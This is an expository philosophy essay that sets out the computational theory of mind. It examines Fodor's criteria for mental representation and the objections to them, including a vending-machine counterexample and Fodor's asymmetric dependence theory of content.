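# What separates computing systems that have minds from those that only compute: the criteria of Fodor, Dretske, Burge, Bermúdez and Carruthers

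## Computing without a mind: the problem and its terms

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation that the brain or some other physical system carries out. It took its modern form in the mid-twentieth century, when digital computers first appeared, and for many years it was the orthodox view in cognitive science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, its supporters hold that the mind is literally a computing system, whatever the differences between neurons and silicon.

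A pocket calculator computes too, but hardly anyone believes it thinks. So if the theory is true, something besides computation must separate systems that have minds from those that only compute. Jerry Fodor looked for it in the kinds of property to which a system can respond, and later in the pattern of causes behind its symbols. Fred Dretske looked at how a system codes information, and later at how it learns. Tyler Burge put the boundary at perception, José Luis Bermúdez at a simple kind of reasoning that needs no language, and Peter Carruthers at an internal organisation of beliefs and desires. In the doctoral thesis *Mindedness* (University of Sheffield), Aguilera Dreyse (2013) argued that all five proposals fail, mostly because artefacts that nobody has good reason to credit with a mind would satisfy them.

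"Mind" here means thought and representation. Whether a system is also conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question.

### Content, information and error

The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, give a small example. The head replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with 0, moving on after each change, and halts at a blank, so 011 becomes 100. The rules depend only on the shapes of the marks. Philosophers call this aspect of a computation its syntax, and it does not determine what the marks stand for.

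Thoughts stand for things. In an example from Aguilera Dreyse, Peter looks out of the window, sees rain and picks up his umbrella. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that he believes it is raining and wants to keep dry. This belief-desire explanation works only because the belief and the desire have content, which is what a state is about, or how it represents the world as being. According to the computational theory, physical states in Peter's brain cause one another in roughly the way that premises lead to a conclusion. The theory therefore needs an account of how these states come to have content, which Turing's mathematics does not provide.

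A road sign with a picture of an aeroplane means that an airport is near only because people have agreed to use it that way, so its content is derived. A person's belief that it is raining has original content, because its content does not depend on anyone's agreement or interpretation. A mental representation is an internal state whose content is original and belongs to the system's own mental life.

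The usual starting point for explaining original content is a humbler relation that exists without any minds. The rings of a tree indicate its age, and the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature of the room. Such states carry information: they go together with some condition reliably enough to indicate it. Dretske's definition of 1981 is strict. A signal *r* carries the information that a source is *F* when the conditional probability of *F*, given *r*, is 1:

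P(*F* | *r*) = 1

Colombo and Piccinini use a looser notion of information, because every real channel has some noise. For them a signal carries information about whatever it makes more probable, so P(*F* | *r*) need only be greater than P(*F*).

Beliefs can be false, which philosophers call misrepresentation. Peter may believe that it is raining when in fact a neighbour's hose is spraying the window. Dretske's strict definition of information does not allow for misrepresentation. If *r* can occur while the source is not *F*, then the probability of *F* given *r* is below 1, and *r* never carried the information that the source was *F*. When a tree grows no ring in a year of drought, its rings fail to indicate its age exactly, but they do not misrepresent it.

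An informational theory on which a state means whatever reliably causes it has trouble explaining misrepresentation. Suppose that cows cause a certain state in Peter, and that some horses, seen at dusk, cause it too. If the state means "cow", Peter is mistaken about the horses. But the state reliably indicates "cow or horse at dusk", and if that is its content, Peter is right every time. This is called the disjunction problem, and it arises for unwanted causes of many kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* includes blows to the head among them, which nobody would want to count as part of a thought's meaning. Philosophers sometimes treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as two aspects of the same issue, but the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* call this perhaps too quick. For example, a mention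 of milk, rather than a cow, may cause Peter to think of cows without causing him to believe anything false.

### From people to thermostats

Given these notions, the computational theory needs a further condition, because carrying information requires little and computing requires less than having a mind does. Fodor thought it likely that the difference between human minds and those of other creatures is "largely quantitative", a matter of how much inference they do. If people think because they compute, then an animal that computes a little less should think a little less, and so should the next simpler animal. Small steps of this kind lead down to the paramecium, a single-celled organism. A similar series runs from people through computers to thermostats.

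Fodor saw the danger himself. In a 1986 passage that Aguilera Dreyse quotes, he considered Descartes' solution of declaring the lower animals mere machines. A computational theorist cannot use this solution, because she already holds that some machines, namely people, have mental representations, and she would have to explain why other machines lack them.

Aguilera Dreyse holds that ordinary thermostats and paramecia are not computers, because they cannot run a program, and so are not candidates for a mind. This rules out some simple systems, but the theorist still has to find a principled reason for denying minds to some of the systems that do compute. Colombo and Piccinini mention researchers who credit plants, fungi and single-celled organisms with at least some mental capacities. These researchers don't find it absurd that such simple systems could have minds, so they will see no need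 to avoid that conclusion.

### The false dilemma

Scientists can explain behaviour at more than one level. A rat that hears a sudden loud noise contracts the muscles of its face and body because a chain of four synapses carries the signal from the auditory nerve to a motor neuron in the spine. When an experimenter repeatedly touches the siphon of the sea slug *Aplysia*, the slug withdraws it less and less because its sensory neurons release less transmitter. Both explanations are complete at the physical level, without symbols or beliefs. The example of Peter's umbrella requires an explanation at the psychological level. The computational level lies between the physical and the psychological, and there scientists describe how a system encodes, stores and transforms information. David Marr's well-known theory of vision, for example, describes how an image is processed from abrupt changes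 of brightness on the retina into a three-dimensional description of an object. The intermediate states in this process don't correspond to anything the viewer would recognise as a thought.

Insects make the middle level matter. Honeybees find their way over long distances, seldom get lost, and tell one another by dancing where food lies. Neither reflexes nor conditioning seem enough to explain this, and some philosophers, Carruthers among them, have concluded that bees have minds. Aguilera Dreyse reconstructed the reasoning in roughly these steps:

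1. We may credit an animal with a mind if, and only if, no other kind of explanation gives the best account of its behaviour.
2. Physical explanation does not give the best account of certain things that insects do.
3. So we may credit insects that do those things with minds.

The conclusion follows only if we add an unstated premise, that physical explanation is the only alternative to psychological explanation. The argument is then valid, but the premise is false if computational explanation is a separate alternative. A system that only computes may produce behaviour too complex for reflex or conditioning to explain, which is why the argument is called a "false dilemma".

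Exposing the missing premise does not show that bees are mindless, and Aguilera Dreyse recommended describing insects computationally while staying neutral about their minds. A computational explanation also counts only so far against a psychological one, because both can be true. If the computational theory is true, there is a computational explanation of Peter's picking up his umbrella, and Peter still has beliefs. For the bee, one has to show that talk of beliefs and desires would add nothing, neither predicting more nor bringing further cases under one heading. This is harder to establish than the existence of a navigation algorithm.

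### The rovers and the gut

The computational level is a real alternative only if some systems compute without having a mind. Aguilera Dreyse offered two main cases and also discussed the digger wasp.

His artificial case is the pair of rovers, Opportunity and Curiosity, that were exploring Mars when he wrote. They navigate, regulate their own temperature, collect geological data and transmit them to Earth. Engineers send them instructions, but signals take time to arrive, so the rovers must do much on their own, including monitoring themselves and making some decisions about their course. This independence matters because we would explain the movements of a remote-controlled toy by referring to the person holding the controls. If a rover finds and examines a stone, we have to mention the information its instruments have picked up from the stone, and the procedures that operate on that information,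 to explain what it does next. The explanation also implies that the rover would have run different procedures if the stone had had a different composition. We don't need to add that the rover wondered what the stone was made of, or wanted to know.

The biological case is the enteric nervous system, a network of about a hundred million neurons in the wall of the human gut. It regulates secretion, absorption and blood flow, and makes different stretches of the intestine contract and relax in a coordinated order. It produces these movements by combining signals from the brain with signals about the intestine's mechanical and chemical state, but it works largely independently of the brain. Physiologists have nicknamed it "the gut brain", but hardly anyone would say that it has beliefs.

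The rovers undoubtedly contain computers, but because engineers built them, one may suspect that whatever meaning their internal states have comes from the engineers. That suspicion doesn't arise for the gut, which nobody designed, but it is less certain that the gut computes. Aguilera Dreyse called it a good candidate and left open whether it is a genuine digital computer.

### Must a computing system be programmable?

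He had reason to hesitate, because he had set a high standard for what counts as a computer. In his sense, a computer handles symbols and is universal. Its inner workings must be flexible enough that one could in principle program it to run any algorithm, even if it never actually does many different things. This excludes the electronic calculators of the 1960s, whose fixed circuits perform arithmetic and cannot be reprogrammed.

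Aguilera Dreyse appealed to Turing for this standard but wrongly described Turing machines in general as universal. Turing showed that some special machines can read another machine's rules from their tape and imitate it, and only these are universal. The digit-flipping machine described above is a Turing machine, but it can only flip digits. Most Turing machines are not programmable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Its entry calls the mind a "computing system" rather than a "computer", following the philosopher David Chalmers, because "computer" suggests a programmable device and a computational theorist need not claim that the mind is one.

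The mechanistic account of computing, which Gualtiero Piccinini has done much to develop, has no such requirement. As Colombo and Piccinini state it, a physical system computes when it is a mechanism whose function is to transform variables according to a rule, and the rule does not depend on the physical medium. For example, engineers can build an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, with voltages, water pressure or anything else that has two distinguishable states. They can also make many kinds of blood pump, but every one has to move blood, so pumping blood is not computing. Fingernails do not compute either, because computing is not part of their function. Supporters of the account disagree about whether a mechanism's function consists in what it now contributes to the organism's goals or in what its ancestors did that led to their survival, but on either view the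 function does not depend on an observer.

By this measure, the old calculator computes. The gut's nervous system is also a reasonable candidate, although Colombo and Piccinini acknowledge a dispute over whether computing is a function of brains and not of stomachs. The chemistry of digestion depends on its medium as much as pumping does, but the signals that time the contractions look more like computation, since their pattern seems to be what matters.

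The broader account also handles the false dilemma better. No one has shown that a bee's navigation system could be reprogrammed to run arbitrary algorithms, and Aguilera Dreyse himself thought that insects probably navigate with a module specific to that task. If computing requires programmability, bees may not compute, and then the middle level does not offer the alternative explanation of their behaviour that he wanted. The same requirement might exclude the human brain. Several neuroscientists have objected to the computational theory because the mind is not, in their view, a programmable general-purpose machine. Defenders usually reply that the theory does not claim it is one, but they cannot give this reply if they define computing as requiring programmability.

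Requiring computing systems to be programmable excluded thermostats and paramecia. Without that requirement, far more systems count as computing, many of them very simple, so the condition that separates minds from other computing systems has to exclude more of them.

### Syntax, designers and users

One objection to the idea of mindless computing is that a computational description describes only syntax. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, argued for a "formality condition", according to which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations and not to what they mean. One might infer that the computational level is just the psychological level with the meaning left out, and so would not describe a separate class of things in the world. This inference relies on a distinction that Egan draws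 in *How to Think about Mental Content* between a representation's vehicle, which is the physical state that produces behaviour, and its content.

Aguilera Dreyse replied that real computing systems do more than manipulate vehicles according to rules. Two machines can run the same algorithm while processing different information and performing different tasks, just as the same algebraic operation can be used to calculate a tax bill or a trajectory. To explain the rover's success with the stone, we have to mention that some of its states carry information about the stone. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019) give this reply some independent support by arguing that a system's internal mechanism is not enough to determine what it computes, and that its surroundings play an essential part.

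The objection fails even if one rejects that reply. Whether computation needs representation is disputed. Dewhurst locates the disagreement in individuation, or whether one must mention representation to say which computation a system performs. On the mechanistic account one need not, and a system can compute even if its states represent nothing. Mindless computing would then be mere syntax, as the objector says, but rovers and calculators would still really compute without a mind. The objection works only if computation requires representation and representation requires a mind. Someone who thinks that carrying information is enough representation for computing will deny that representation requires a mind.

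Another objection is that the rovers are artefacts. John Haugeland wrote in 1981 that the meaning of a computer's symbols is "essentially borrowed", like that of smoke signals and writing. On this view, the rovers are not an example of computing without minds, because the engineers' minds are involved. Some philosophers go further and hold that only a process without purposes of its own, such as natural selection, can give a system its own functions or intelligence.

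Aguilera Dreyse found it suspicious to rule out by definition that any artefact could ever become intelligent. But he relied mainly on the example of the gut, whose organisation comes from evolution and whose signals mean nothing to any user. This is a fair answer to Haugeland if the gut computes. The objection can also be answered for the rovers. The numbers on a thermometer have derived content because people chose the scale, but the height of the mercury would still vary with the temperature if nobody ever read the instrument. Similarly, an engineer may decide what to call a variable in the rover's memory, but once the rover is built, the variable correlates with the stone whatever it is called. The objection shows that the rovers may lack original content, and so may lack minds, but not that their computing exists only in the mind of an interpreter.

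Searle made a more radical claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* His earlier and more famous argument, the Chinese Room, imagined a man who follows a program's rules for handling Chinese characters but understands no Chinese, and it concluded that syntax is not enough for meaning. In the later paper, Searle added that syntax is not a physical feature of anything. Physical states count as zeros and ones only because an observer assigns them those values. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, since some pattern of molecular movement in it must have the right structure. The user of an ordinary computer supplies the interpretation, but the brain has no user, so Searle concluded that it computes nothing in itself. He said the same of a nail that goes a certain distance into a board.

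The example of the gut doesn't answer Searle, because he would say the same of the gut as of the nail. The better reply is about causes. A Wordstar program could be about 137,000 lines long, and to run it a system must do more than pass through one sequence of states that matches one run. The system must be built so that it would still have done what the program prescribes if it had been in a different state or received a different input. Chalmers made this point against a similar argument by Hilary Putnam. Few physical systems pass this test for any program of interest, and walls are not among them. Searle anticipated this reply and thought it irrelevant, because an observer would still have to assign the symbols even under a tighter definition of computation. That seems too strong. We choose which voltage to label 1, but our choice doesn't determine whether the circuit treats two voltages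 differently or what follows from each.

### What a counterexample can refute

The remaining objection is that the argument begs the question. Aguilera Dreyse says that some systems compute without having minds, but someone who thinks all biological computing is mental will not accept that these systems lack minds. He returns to the example of the gut, replying that anyone who credits insects with minds simply because their brains compute must also credit the intestine with one, which he considers wholly implausible.

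It is implausible that the gut thinks, though perhaps not for the reason he needs. The gut is part of a person, and we may refuse to say that it thinks for the same reason we refuse to say that the visual cortex does, which is that thinking is something whole creatures do. That explanation doesn't apply to the rovers, because they aren't parts of anything, but opinions about rovers are also less firm.

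His treatment of the five proposals has the same form as this answer, and it helps to see exactly what such an argument can do. Take any proposed mark of the mental, C, and some artefact. The following statements cannot all be true:

- Everything that satisfies C has a mind.
- The artefact satisfies C.
- The artefact has no mind.

A philosopher who is sure that the artefact satisfies C and has no mind must give up the claim that C is sufficient for a mind. She can still hold that C is necessary, meaning that everything with a mind satisfies C, because only a mind that lacks C would refute that claim. Much of what the five philosophers describe could therefore belong in a longer list of conditions, even if every counterexample is sound.

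A counterexample of this kind also does not refute a theory that is only about content. Such a theory may take for granted that a creature has thoughts and explain only why a thought is about cows rather than horses. Suppose the vending machine that Aguilera Dreyse used against Fodor has a state that stands in the same relation to coins as the thought does to cows. Then that relation is not enough to make a mind, but the theory may still be right about why the thought is about cows. So we have to ask what each author meant their proposal to explain.

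One can also challenge the claim that the artefact satisfies C, and disputes of this sort often depend on that claim. If a criterion mentions learning or perception, a machine may meet it on one reading of those words and fall far short of it on another.

Finally, someone may keep the criterion and accept that the artefact has a mind, if only a very simple one. Researchers who find mental capacities in plants and single cells have already accepted something comparable, and it is no contradiction to say the same of a rover. Aguilera Dreyse can oppose this with more than an intuition, since he holds that we should credit a system with a mind only when doing so explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A defender of the rover's mind would have to point to something it does that we can predict or understand better by saying that it believes there is a stone ahead than by describing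 its program and sensors.

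## Fodor: responding to what no law mentions, and causal links that depend on others

In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Fodor tried to block the argument that if people have mental representations, so do single-celled animals and thermostats. He proposed that a system is a plausible candidate for having mental representations if and only if it can respond selectively to properties that figure in no law of nature. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he took up a different problem, which is that a symbol in the mind has many causes and only some of them bear on its meaning. He refined his solution in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990).

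### Left shoes and crumpled shirts

The frequency of light is a lawful property, or "nomic" in Fodor's terminology, because physical laws relate it to other magnitudes. Being a left shoe is not a nomic property. Many laws apply to a left shoe because of its mass or chemical composition, but none applies because it is a left shoe. Being a house and being a crumpled shirt are also non-nomic properties.

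Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, explains Fodor's puzzle with the example of Fred, who irons his crumpled shirts. A shirt's being crumpled seems to explain why Fred irons it. But being a crumpled shirt is not a lawful property, so there can't be a law that people who see crumpled shirts iron them. Crumpled shirts also vary so much in shape, colour and fabric that they have no single effect on the eye. So it is unclear how the shirt's being crumpled can have anything to do with what Fred does.

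Fodor's solution was that Fred represents the shirt as crumpled. The process has three steps:

1. The shirt reflects light in a certain way, and by the laws of psychophysics this light causes certain states in Fred's senses.
2. These states carry information about the light, and they serve as premises for an inference whose conclusion is that the thing in front of him is a crumpled shirt.
3. Given Fred's other beliefs and desires, there is a lawful connection between his taking something to be a crumpled shirt and his ironing it.

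Every step obeys laws, but those laws mention only light, sensory states and what Fred takes to be so, not crumpled shirts. Fodor called selective response to non-lawful properties "the great evolutionary problem" that mental representation solved.

Transducers, such as the light-sensitive cells of the retina, carry out the first step. They turn physical energy into a signal without drawing any inference. Fodor held that transducers respond selectively only to lawful properties, and that for any lawful property someone could in principle build a transducer. The output of transducers is patchy and changeable. As we walk towards a house, its image on the retina grows, and the light changes with the time of day, yet we still see one house of one size. Fodor credited this to "input systems", specialised mechanisms that infer what is out there from the transducers' signals. Their results then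 go to the part of the mind that forms beliefs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) defended this account of perception against the psychologist James Gibson, who held that perceivers pick up constant properties of their surroundings directly. They held that perceiving involves inferring, and that inferring consists in transforming mental representations. Someone who agrees with Gibson can accept that an animal responds to houses but deny that it infers anything, so for her the criterion would prove little.

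Paramecia fail the criterion because they have only transducers. A paramecium swims away from strong light, and light intensity is a lawful property. It may swim away from a white house in bright sunshine, but the fact that the object is a house plays no part in explaining why the paramecium moves.

### A vending machine that gives change

Aguilera Dreyse objected that a vending machine would satisfy the criterion. His machine sells a single drink for one pound and takes only UK coins. A coin acceptor tells the coins apart by size, weight and magnetic content. A computer adds up their values, checks whether the customer has paid enough and calculates the change. One mechanism releases the drink and another releases the change. Most vending machines are simpler, but he stipulated that this one contains a genuine programmable computer.

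A customer can pay with a pound coin, with two fifties or with a hundred pennies. If *a* to *g* are the numbers of coins worth 1p, 2p, 5p, 10p, 20p, 50p and £1, the exact payments are the whole-number solutions, with zeros allowed, of

*a* + 2*b* + 5*c* + 10*d* + 20*e* + 50*f* + 100*g* = 100

There are 4,563 of them, and the machine releases a drink for every one. When a customer overpays, the machine computes

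*x* − 1 = *y*

where *x* is the sum inserted and *y* is the change, both in pounds. For a fifty and three twenties, which make £1.10, it returns 10p.

Being worth a pound is a non-lawful property. No law of physics mentions it, and the 4,563 payments have no size, weight or magnetic content in common. The coin acceptor works as a transducer, and the adding that follows looks like the inference Fodor required. By his criterion, the machine is a candidate for having mental representations. Aguilera Dreyse considers this conclusion absurd.

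Aguilera Dreyse discussed two replies that Fodor might give. One is that the machine detects only a limited set of physical features, while a person who recognises houses copes with an open-ended variety. Aguilera Dreyse answered that human senses are limited too, since we cannot see ultrasonic waves or magnetic fields, and that 4,563 combinations is already a wide variety. But a system with limited senses can still recognise an open-ended variety of things. A person with ordinary eyesight can recognise a house of a design she has never seen, whereas the machine cannot accept an unfamiliar coin. Its thousands of combinations come from seven kinds of coin and the ability to add. Fodor has the stronger argument here, although his criterion leaves open how much variety is enough.

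He could also say that when someone inserts two 50p coins, the machine's behaviour doesn't show whether it is responding to their value or just to two discs of a certain size, weight and magnetic content. Aguilera Dreyse replied that the value explains more. The machine does the same thing for every combination worth a pound, and it gives the right change for every larger sum. If we described only the discs, we would need thousands of separate explanations and would miss what the cases have in common.

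### Value or metal

We can test that reply with coins whose metal doesn't match their value. Suppose a forger makes a worthless disc that matches a pound coin in size, weight and magnetic content, and the machine releases a drink for it. This doesn't yet show that the machine isn't responding to value, because a good forgery would also fool a cashier, and nobody concludes that cashiers have no thoughts about money.

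A coin that goes out of use is a better test. In October 2017 the round pound coin, which was in circulation when Aguilera Dreyse wrote, stopped being legal tender in Britain, and a twelve-sided coin replaced it. A cashier who had heard the news would refuse the old coin, although it looked and weighed the same as it had the day before. The machine would have kept accepting the old coin and rejecting the new one unless a technician had adjusted it, because it responds to a coin's physical properties and not to whether the coin is legal tender. It gives the right change because engineers stored a table that pairs each kind of disc with a number, and someone has to correct the table when it goes out of date.

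The best generalisation about the machine is therefore that it releases a drink when the stored numbers for the inserted discs add up to at least a hundred. This covers forgeries and old coins as well as good money, and it doesn't mention value.

Fodor's criterion still faces a problem, because no law of physics mentions stored numbers that add up to a hundred either. He might reply that if a device reliably detects a property, the property must be lawful. Campbell similarly argues that a device that gave a certain signal when, and only when, a crumpled shirt was nearby would show that being a crumpled shirt is a lawful property. People don't detect crumpled shirts that reliably, because they make mistakes. But on this reply, a machine's reliability would count against its having representations, so engineers could strengthen the case that it has a mind by making it less reliable.

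Fodor admitted that he had no strict test for telling a response to a non-lawful property from a response to the physical features that happen to accompany it. Campbell lists three signs that he offered instead:

- The creature says that the thing is a shirt, and does not describe the light coming from it.
- Certain physical features are enough to produce the behaviour but are not necessary for it, so that the behaviour goes with shirts more closely than with any one set of features.
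- Other creatures in the same conditions behave differently, because they know different things.

The paramecium shows none of these signs. It retreats from the sun as it does from any other light that is strong enough, and so do all other paramecia. The vending machine shows some of them, since many different sets of discs produce the same drink, and two machines with different tables treat the same coin differently. The machine might even display "£1.00", although engineers chose what it displays.

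Campbell's main objection is that the criterion is circular. Suppose Fred sees a road accident and calls for help. If he had seen a film stunt and taken it for an accident, he would have made the same call for the same reason. The light that reached his eyes and what he concluded from it explain the call, whether or not there really was an accident. A non-lawful property, such as being an accident, helps to explain Fred's behaviour only in the sense that he represents it. So to find out whether a creature responds to such properties, we must already know whether it has representations. Fodor rightly thought it "loopy" to deny that we see shirts, but seeing a shirt is evidence of representation only if it includes recognising it as a shirt, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

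The same circularity affects the vending machine example. On Campbell's reading, a system responds selectively to a property when it perceives something that has the property and this fact helps to explain what it does. If "perceives" only means "detects", the machine meets the first half of the definition. If the word means what it means for people, the machine fails, but then the criterion assumes the difference it was meant to explain. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), an early reply to Fodor, also concluded that counterexamples left his arguments inconclusive.

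### From laws to inference

The criterion also excludes some creatures that it should include. Aguilera Dreyse imagined an animal that can recognise only natural kinds, such as particular plants and animals, which he took to be lawful. This animal works out from the light in its eyes that there is a horse nearby, just as Fred works out that there is a shirt. It would be arbitrary to say that the animal represents nothing until it learns to recognise something non-lawful, such as a left shoe. Fodor's own view of psychology also counts against the criterion. On that view, psychologists explain why people flee from spiders with laws that connect spiders to representations of spiders, and those representations to flight. There would be no such laws if we could represent only what has no lawful connection with our minds.

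Fodor came to accept the point, writing in 1991 that what matters about transducers is that they draw no inferences, not that the properties they detect are lawful. Commenting on his work the same year, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine said that the difference between systems that represent and systems that don't is the kind of lawful relations they can enter into.

Paramecia still fail this revised criterion. The case for the vending machine is now stronger, because it adds up numbers and subtracts the price as well as registering discs. If any computation on states that carry information counts as inference, the machine infers. Fodor could insist that inference has to begin from states that represent something for the system itself. But then we need to know what makes a state represent something before we can use inference to separate systems that have minds from those that only compute.

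### One causal link that depends on another

Fodor's later theory is an answer to this question for the simplest symbols of thought. Philosophers write "cow" in quotation marks for the symbol in a person's head, whatever its physical form, and cow without them for the animal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he was a physicalist throughout his career, so he wanted to explain when "cow" means cow without using words such as "means" or "refers".

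The disjunction problem threatens to make Peter's "cow" mean "cow or horse at dusk", because both animals cause it. Fodor noticed that horses at dusk cause "cow" in Peter only because cows do, since he mistakes them for cows. If cows could not cause "cow", horses could not either. But if Peter learned to look more carefully and horses stopped causing "cow", cows would still cause it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, because the link from horses depends on the link from cows but not the reverse.

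As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, "cow" means cow if these conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause "cow"s.
2. If things of some other kind cause "cow"s because they are of that kind, their doing so depends asymmetrically on cows' causing "cow"s.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that anything that broke the link from cows would break the other links at the same moment.

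The law in the first condition connects the property of being a cow with the symbol. It concerns what would happen if Peter met a cow under suitable conditions, so one accidental pairing is not enough.

The asymmetry condition is meant to allow for both mistakes and harmless stray causes. A mention of milk may make Peter think of cows, but only because "cow" is already tied to cows. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) describes Fodor as trying to explain the robustness of meaning, which is that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it on a given occasion. The same condition is supposed to rule out "cow or horse" as the meaning of "cow". If cows stop causing "cow", cows-or-horses stop too, because horses cause it only because cows do. But the link from cows-or-horses can fail while the link from cows survives.

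The condition about time excludes dependence that lies only in the past. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell came to make dogs salivate during training because food already did, but salivation doesn't mean food. After training, suddenly breaking the link between food and salivation would not break the link between the bell and salivation at the same instant.

### Why not every cow causes a "cow"

A law that cows cause "cow"s seems to require too much, because most cows never cause a thought in Peter or anyone else. In *Psychosemantics* Fodor considered this problem harder than the disjunction problem. Robert Cummins, in a chapter on Fodor called *Covariance II*, says that Fodor never explained why the theory has to cover every cow, and offers a reason himself. If only some cows cause the symbol, it might mean just those cows, or just the black-and-white ones. For the symbol to mean cows in general,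 Fodor needed a law that any cow would cause a "cow" if it had a fair chance, and he had to say what a fair chance is.

For simple sensory properties, Fodor appealed to psychophysics. From the right viewpoint, in the right light and at the right distance, anyone with intact eyes must register that a red thing is red. This doesn't work for cows or horses, because physical conditions can guarantee that someone sees a horse but not that she sees it as a horse. For that, she has to infer something from what she already knows. For protons, the inferences depend on instruments and a good deal of physics.

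Explaining "horse" by what a person already knows would explain one representation by others, which would make the theory circular. Fodor replied that the mechanism does not matter. A person's beliefs about physics connect "proton" to protons, but the meaning of "proton" depends only on the connection, not on how it comes about. Even a false theory can make the connection if it reliably leads to "proton" when there are protons. Fodor counted this as an advantage, since two people with very different beliefs about horses can still both think about horses. He added that the mechanism could be described in purely computational terms, as a device that operates on the forms of symbols.

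Cummins objected that it is easy to avoid the word "means" and still explain nothing. He imagined someone who believes that heat is a fluid called caloric, and who defines caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This definition identifies caloric without circularity but doesn't explain what it is. In the same way, Fodor identifies the mechanism that connects cows with "cow"s as whatever connects them. According to the computational theory, that mechanism works by inference from stored knowledge, so representation explains the connection, but Fodor uses the connection to explain representation. Cummins thought that we could not keep both explanations, and he rejected Fodor's.

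This criticism is fair if the theory is meant to explain how anyone comes to have a first representation. Fodor can still say that the contents of the stored beliefs make no difference to which connection holds, provided that the device would work the same way under a purely formal description. But he must then explain how a formal mechanism could produce connections with the asymmetry he needs, and most of the other objections concern that asymmetry.

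### Whether the links really depend in this way

Cummins also doubted that the asymmetry exists. His example was mice and shrews, but the argument works just as well with cows and horses. Suppose the way cows look causes "cow", and at dusk horses have this cow-look too. To show that the link from horses depends on the link from cows, we imagine that the cow-look no longer causes "cow", and then neither animal causes it. To show that the link from cows doesn't depend on the link from horses, we imagine that horses no longer have the cow-look, and then cows still cause "cow". These two tests break the causal chain in different places. If we break it between the look and the symbol both times, each link depends on the other, and if we break it between the animal and the look both times, neither does. Cummins admitted this doesn't refute Fodor, who could set a separate rule for each case, but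 he thought such rules would no longer explain why the symbol means what it does.

Whether the vending machine satisfies Fodor's conditions depends on where we are allowed to break the causal chain, which the conditions don't specify. Suppose the machine has an internal state that normally occurs when someone inserts a pound coin, and that a forged disc of the same size, weight and magnetic content also causes this state. If a technician changes the settings so that real coins no longer register, the forgeries stop registering too. If the technician instead adds a sensor that detects and rejects the forgeries, real coins still register. By this test, the link from forgeries depends asymmetrically on the link from real coins, and the state means "pound coin". But the link from real coins can also break at the mint, as it did in 2017, when new coins stopped matching the old pattern. Forgeries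 of the old coin would still register after that, so by this test their link doesn't depend on the link from real coins, and the state means at most "disc of this size, weight and magnetic content".

Perception raises the same difficulty for people. Cows cause "cow" in Peter by way of patterns on his retina. If one such pattern were the only route, the link from cows would depend on the link from the pattern, and not the other way round, because the pattern would still cause "cow" if cows changed their appearance. "Cow" would then mean the pattern. But there are many routes, through sight, hearing and smell, so no single pattern is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this raises another problem, because each pattern can cause "cow" independently of the others, and so there may be no basic link on which the rest depend. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory does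 not make symbols mean sensory stimulation, and *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa 1997) challenges both.

The same two philosophers had earlier raised the problem of direct interference with the brain. If "cow" is a pattern of firing in some neurons, a well-placed electrode, or perhaps a drug, could produce it. The electrode would work whether or not cows had ever caused the pattern. The link from the electrode to "cow" therefore does not depend on the link from cows to "cow", and the asymmetry condition fails. Since electrodes could produce almost any brain event, hardly any symbol in a real brain would satisfy the theory. Fodor could exempt causes that bypass perception and thought, but he would have to identify them without mentioning meaning.

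Things that people cannot tell apart are also a problem for Fodor's account. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but for a long time everyone called both jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing "jade" would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. The dependence was symmetric, so on Fodor's account "jade" could not mean either mineral alone. It could not mean both together either, because breaking the link from either one would also break the link from jade as a whole.

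These cases lead to a more basic question, also raised in the encyclopedia, of why there should be asymmetric dependence at all. A "cow" is some chemical event among neurons, and there is no obvious chemical reason why horses could produce it only if cows could. The natural explanation is that the symbol means cow and that Peter takes the horse for a cow. But then the dependence comes from the meaning, when the meaning was supposed to come from the dependence. This seems to me the most serious objection to the theory as an explanation of content, since it would remain even if Fodor could deal with the electrodes and the jade.

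### Unicorns and stipulated laws

People think about unicorns, although no unicorn has ever caused a thought. Fodor's theory can handle this better than theories that require actual encounters, because it relies on laws, and a law can hold even if it has never operated. It may be a law that unicorns would cause "unicorn"s if there were any. Alternatively, a thought of a unicorn may be a complex of simpler symbols for a horse and a horn, each of which has real causes. The appeal to laws does not help with Vulcan, the planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed to lie inside the orbit of Mercury, because laws connect properties and Vulcan was supposed to be one particular thing.

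Fodor could also reply that his conditions are only sufficient. He claims that "cow" means cow if the dependences hold, without claiming that nothing else could make it mean cow. If someone doubts that real brains contain such dependences, he can ask her to consider a case in which they do. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this reply, arguing that we cannot consider only hypothetical cases in which the conditions are satisfied, and must ask whether the laws that govern actual thinkers depend on one another as Fodor describes.

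That demand is reasonable. Fodor can stipulate that the dependences hold in an imaginary thinker, but if they hold in nobody's brain, his theory doesn't explain why our own thoughts are about anything. The retreat to sufficient conditions also makes the theory less useful for separating systems with minds from systems without them, because a paramecium or a rover that fails a sufficient condition for representing might still represent something.

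Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, criticised Fodor's later view that the content of a simple symbol depends on its connection with the world and not on its connections with other symbols. Jacob argued that this view deprives content of the causal role we expect it to have. If "cow" means cow purely because of a pattern of laws outside the head, it is hard to see how the fact that it means cow could help cause anything a person does.

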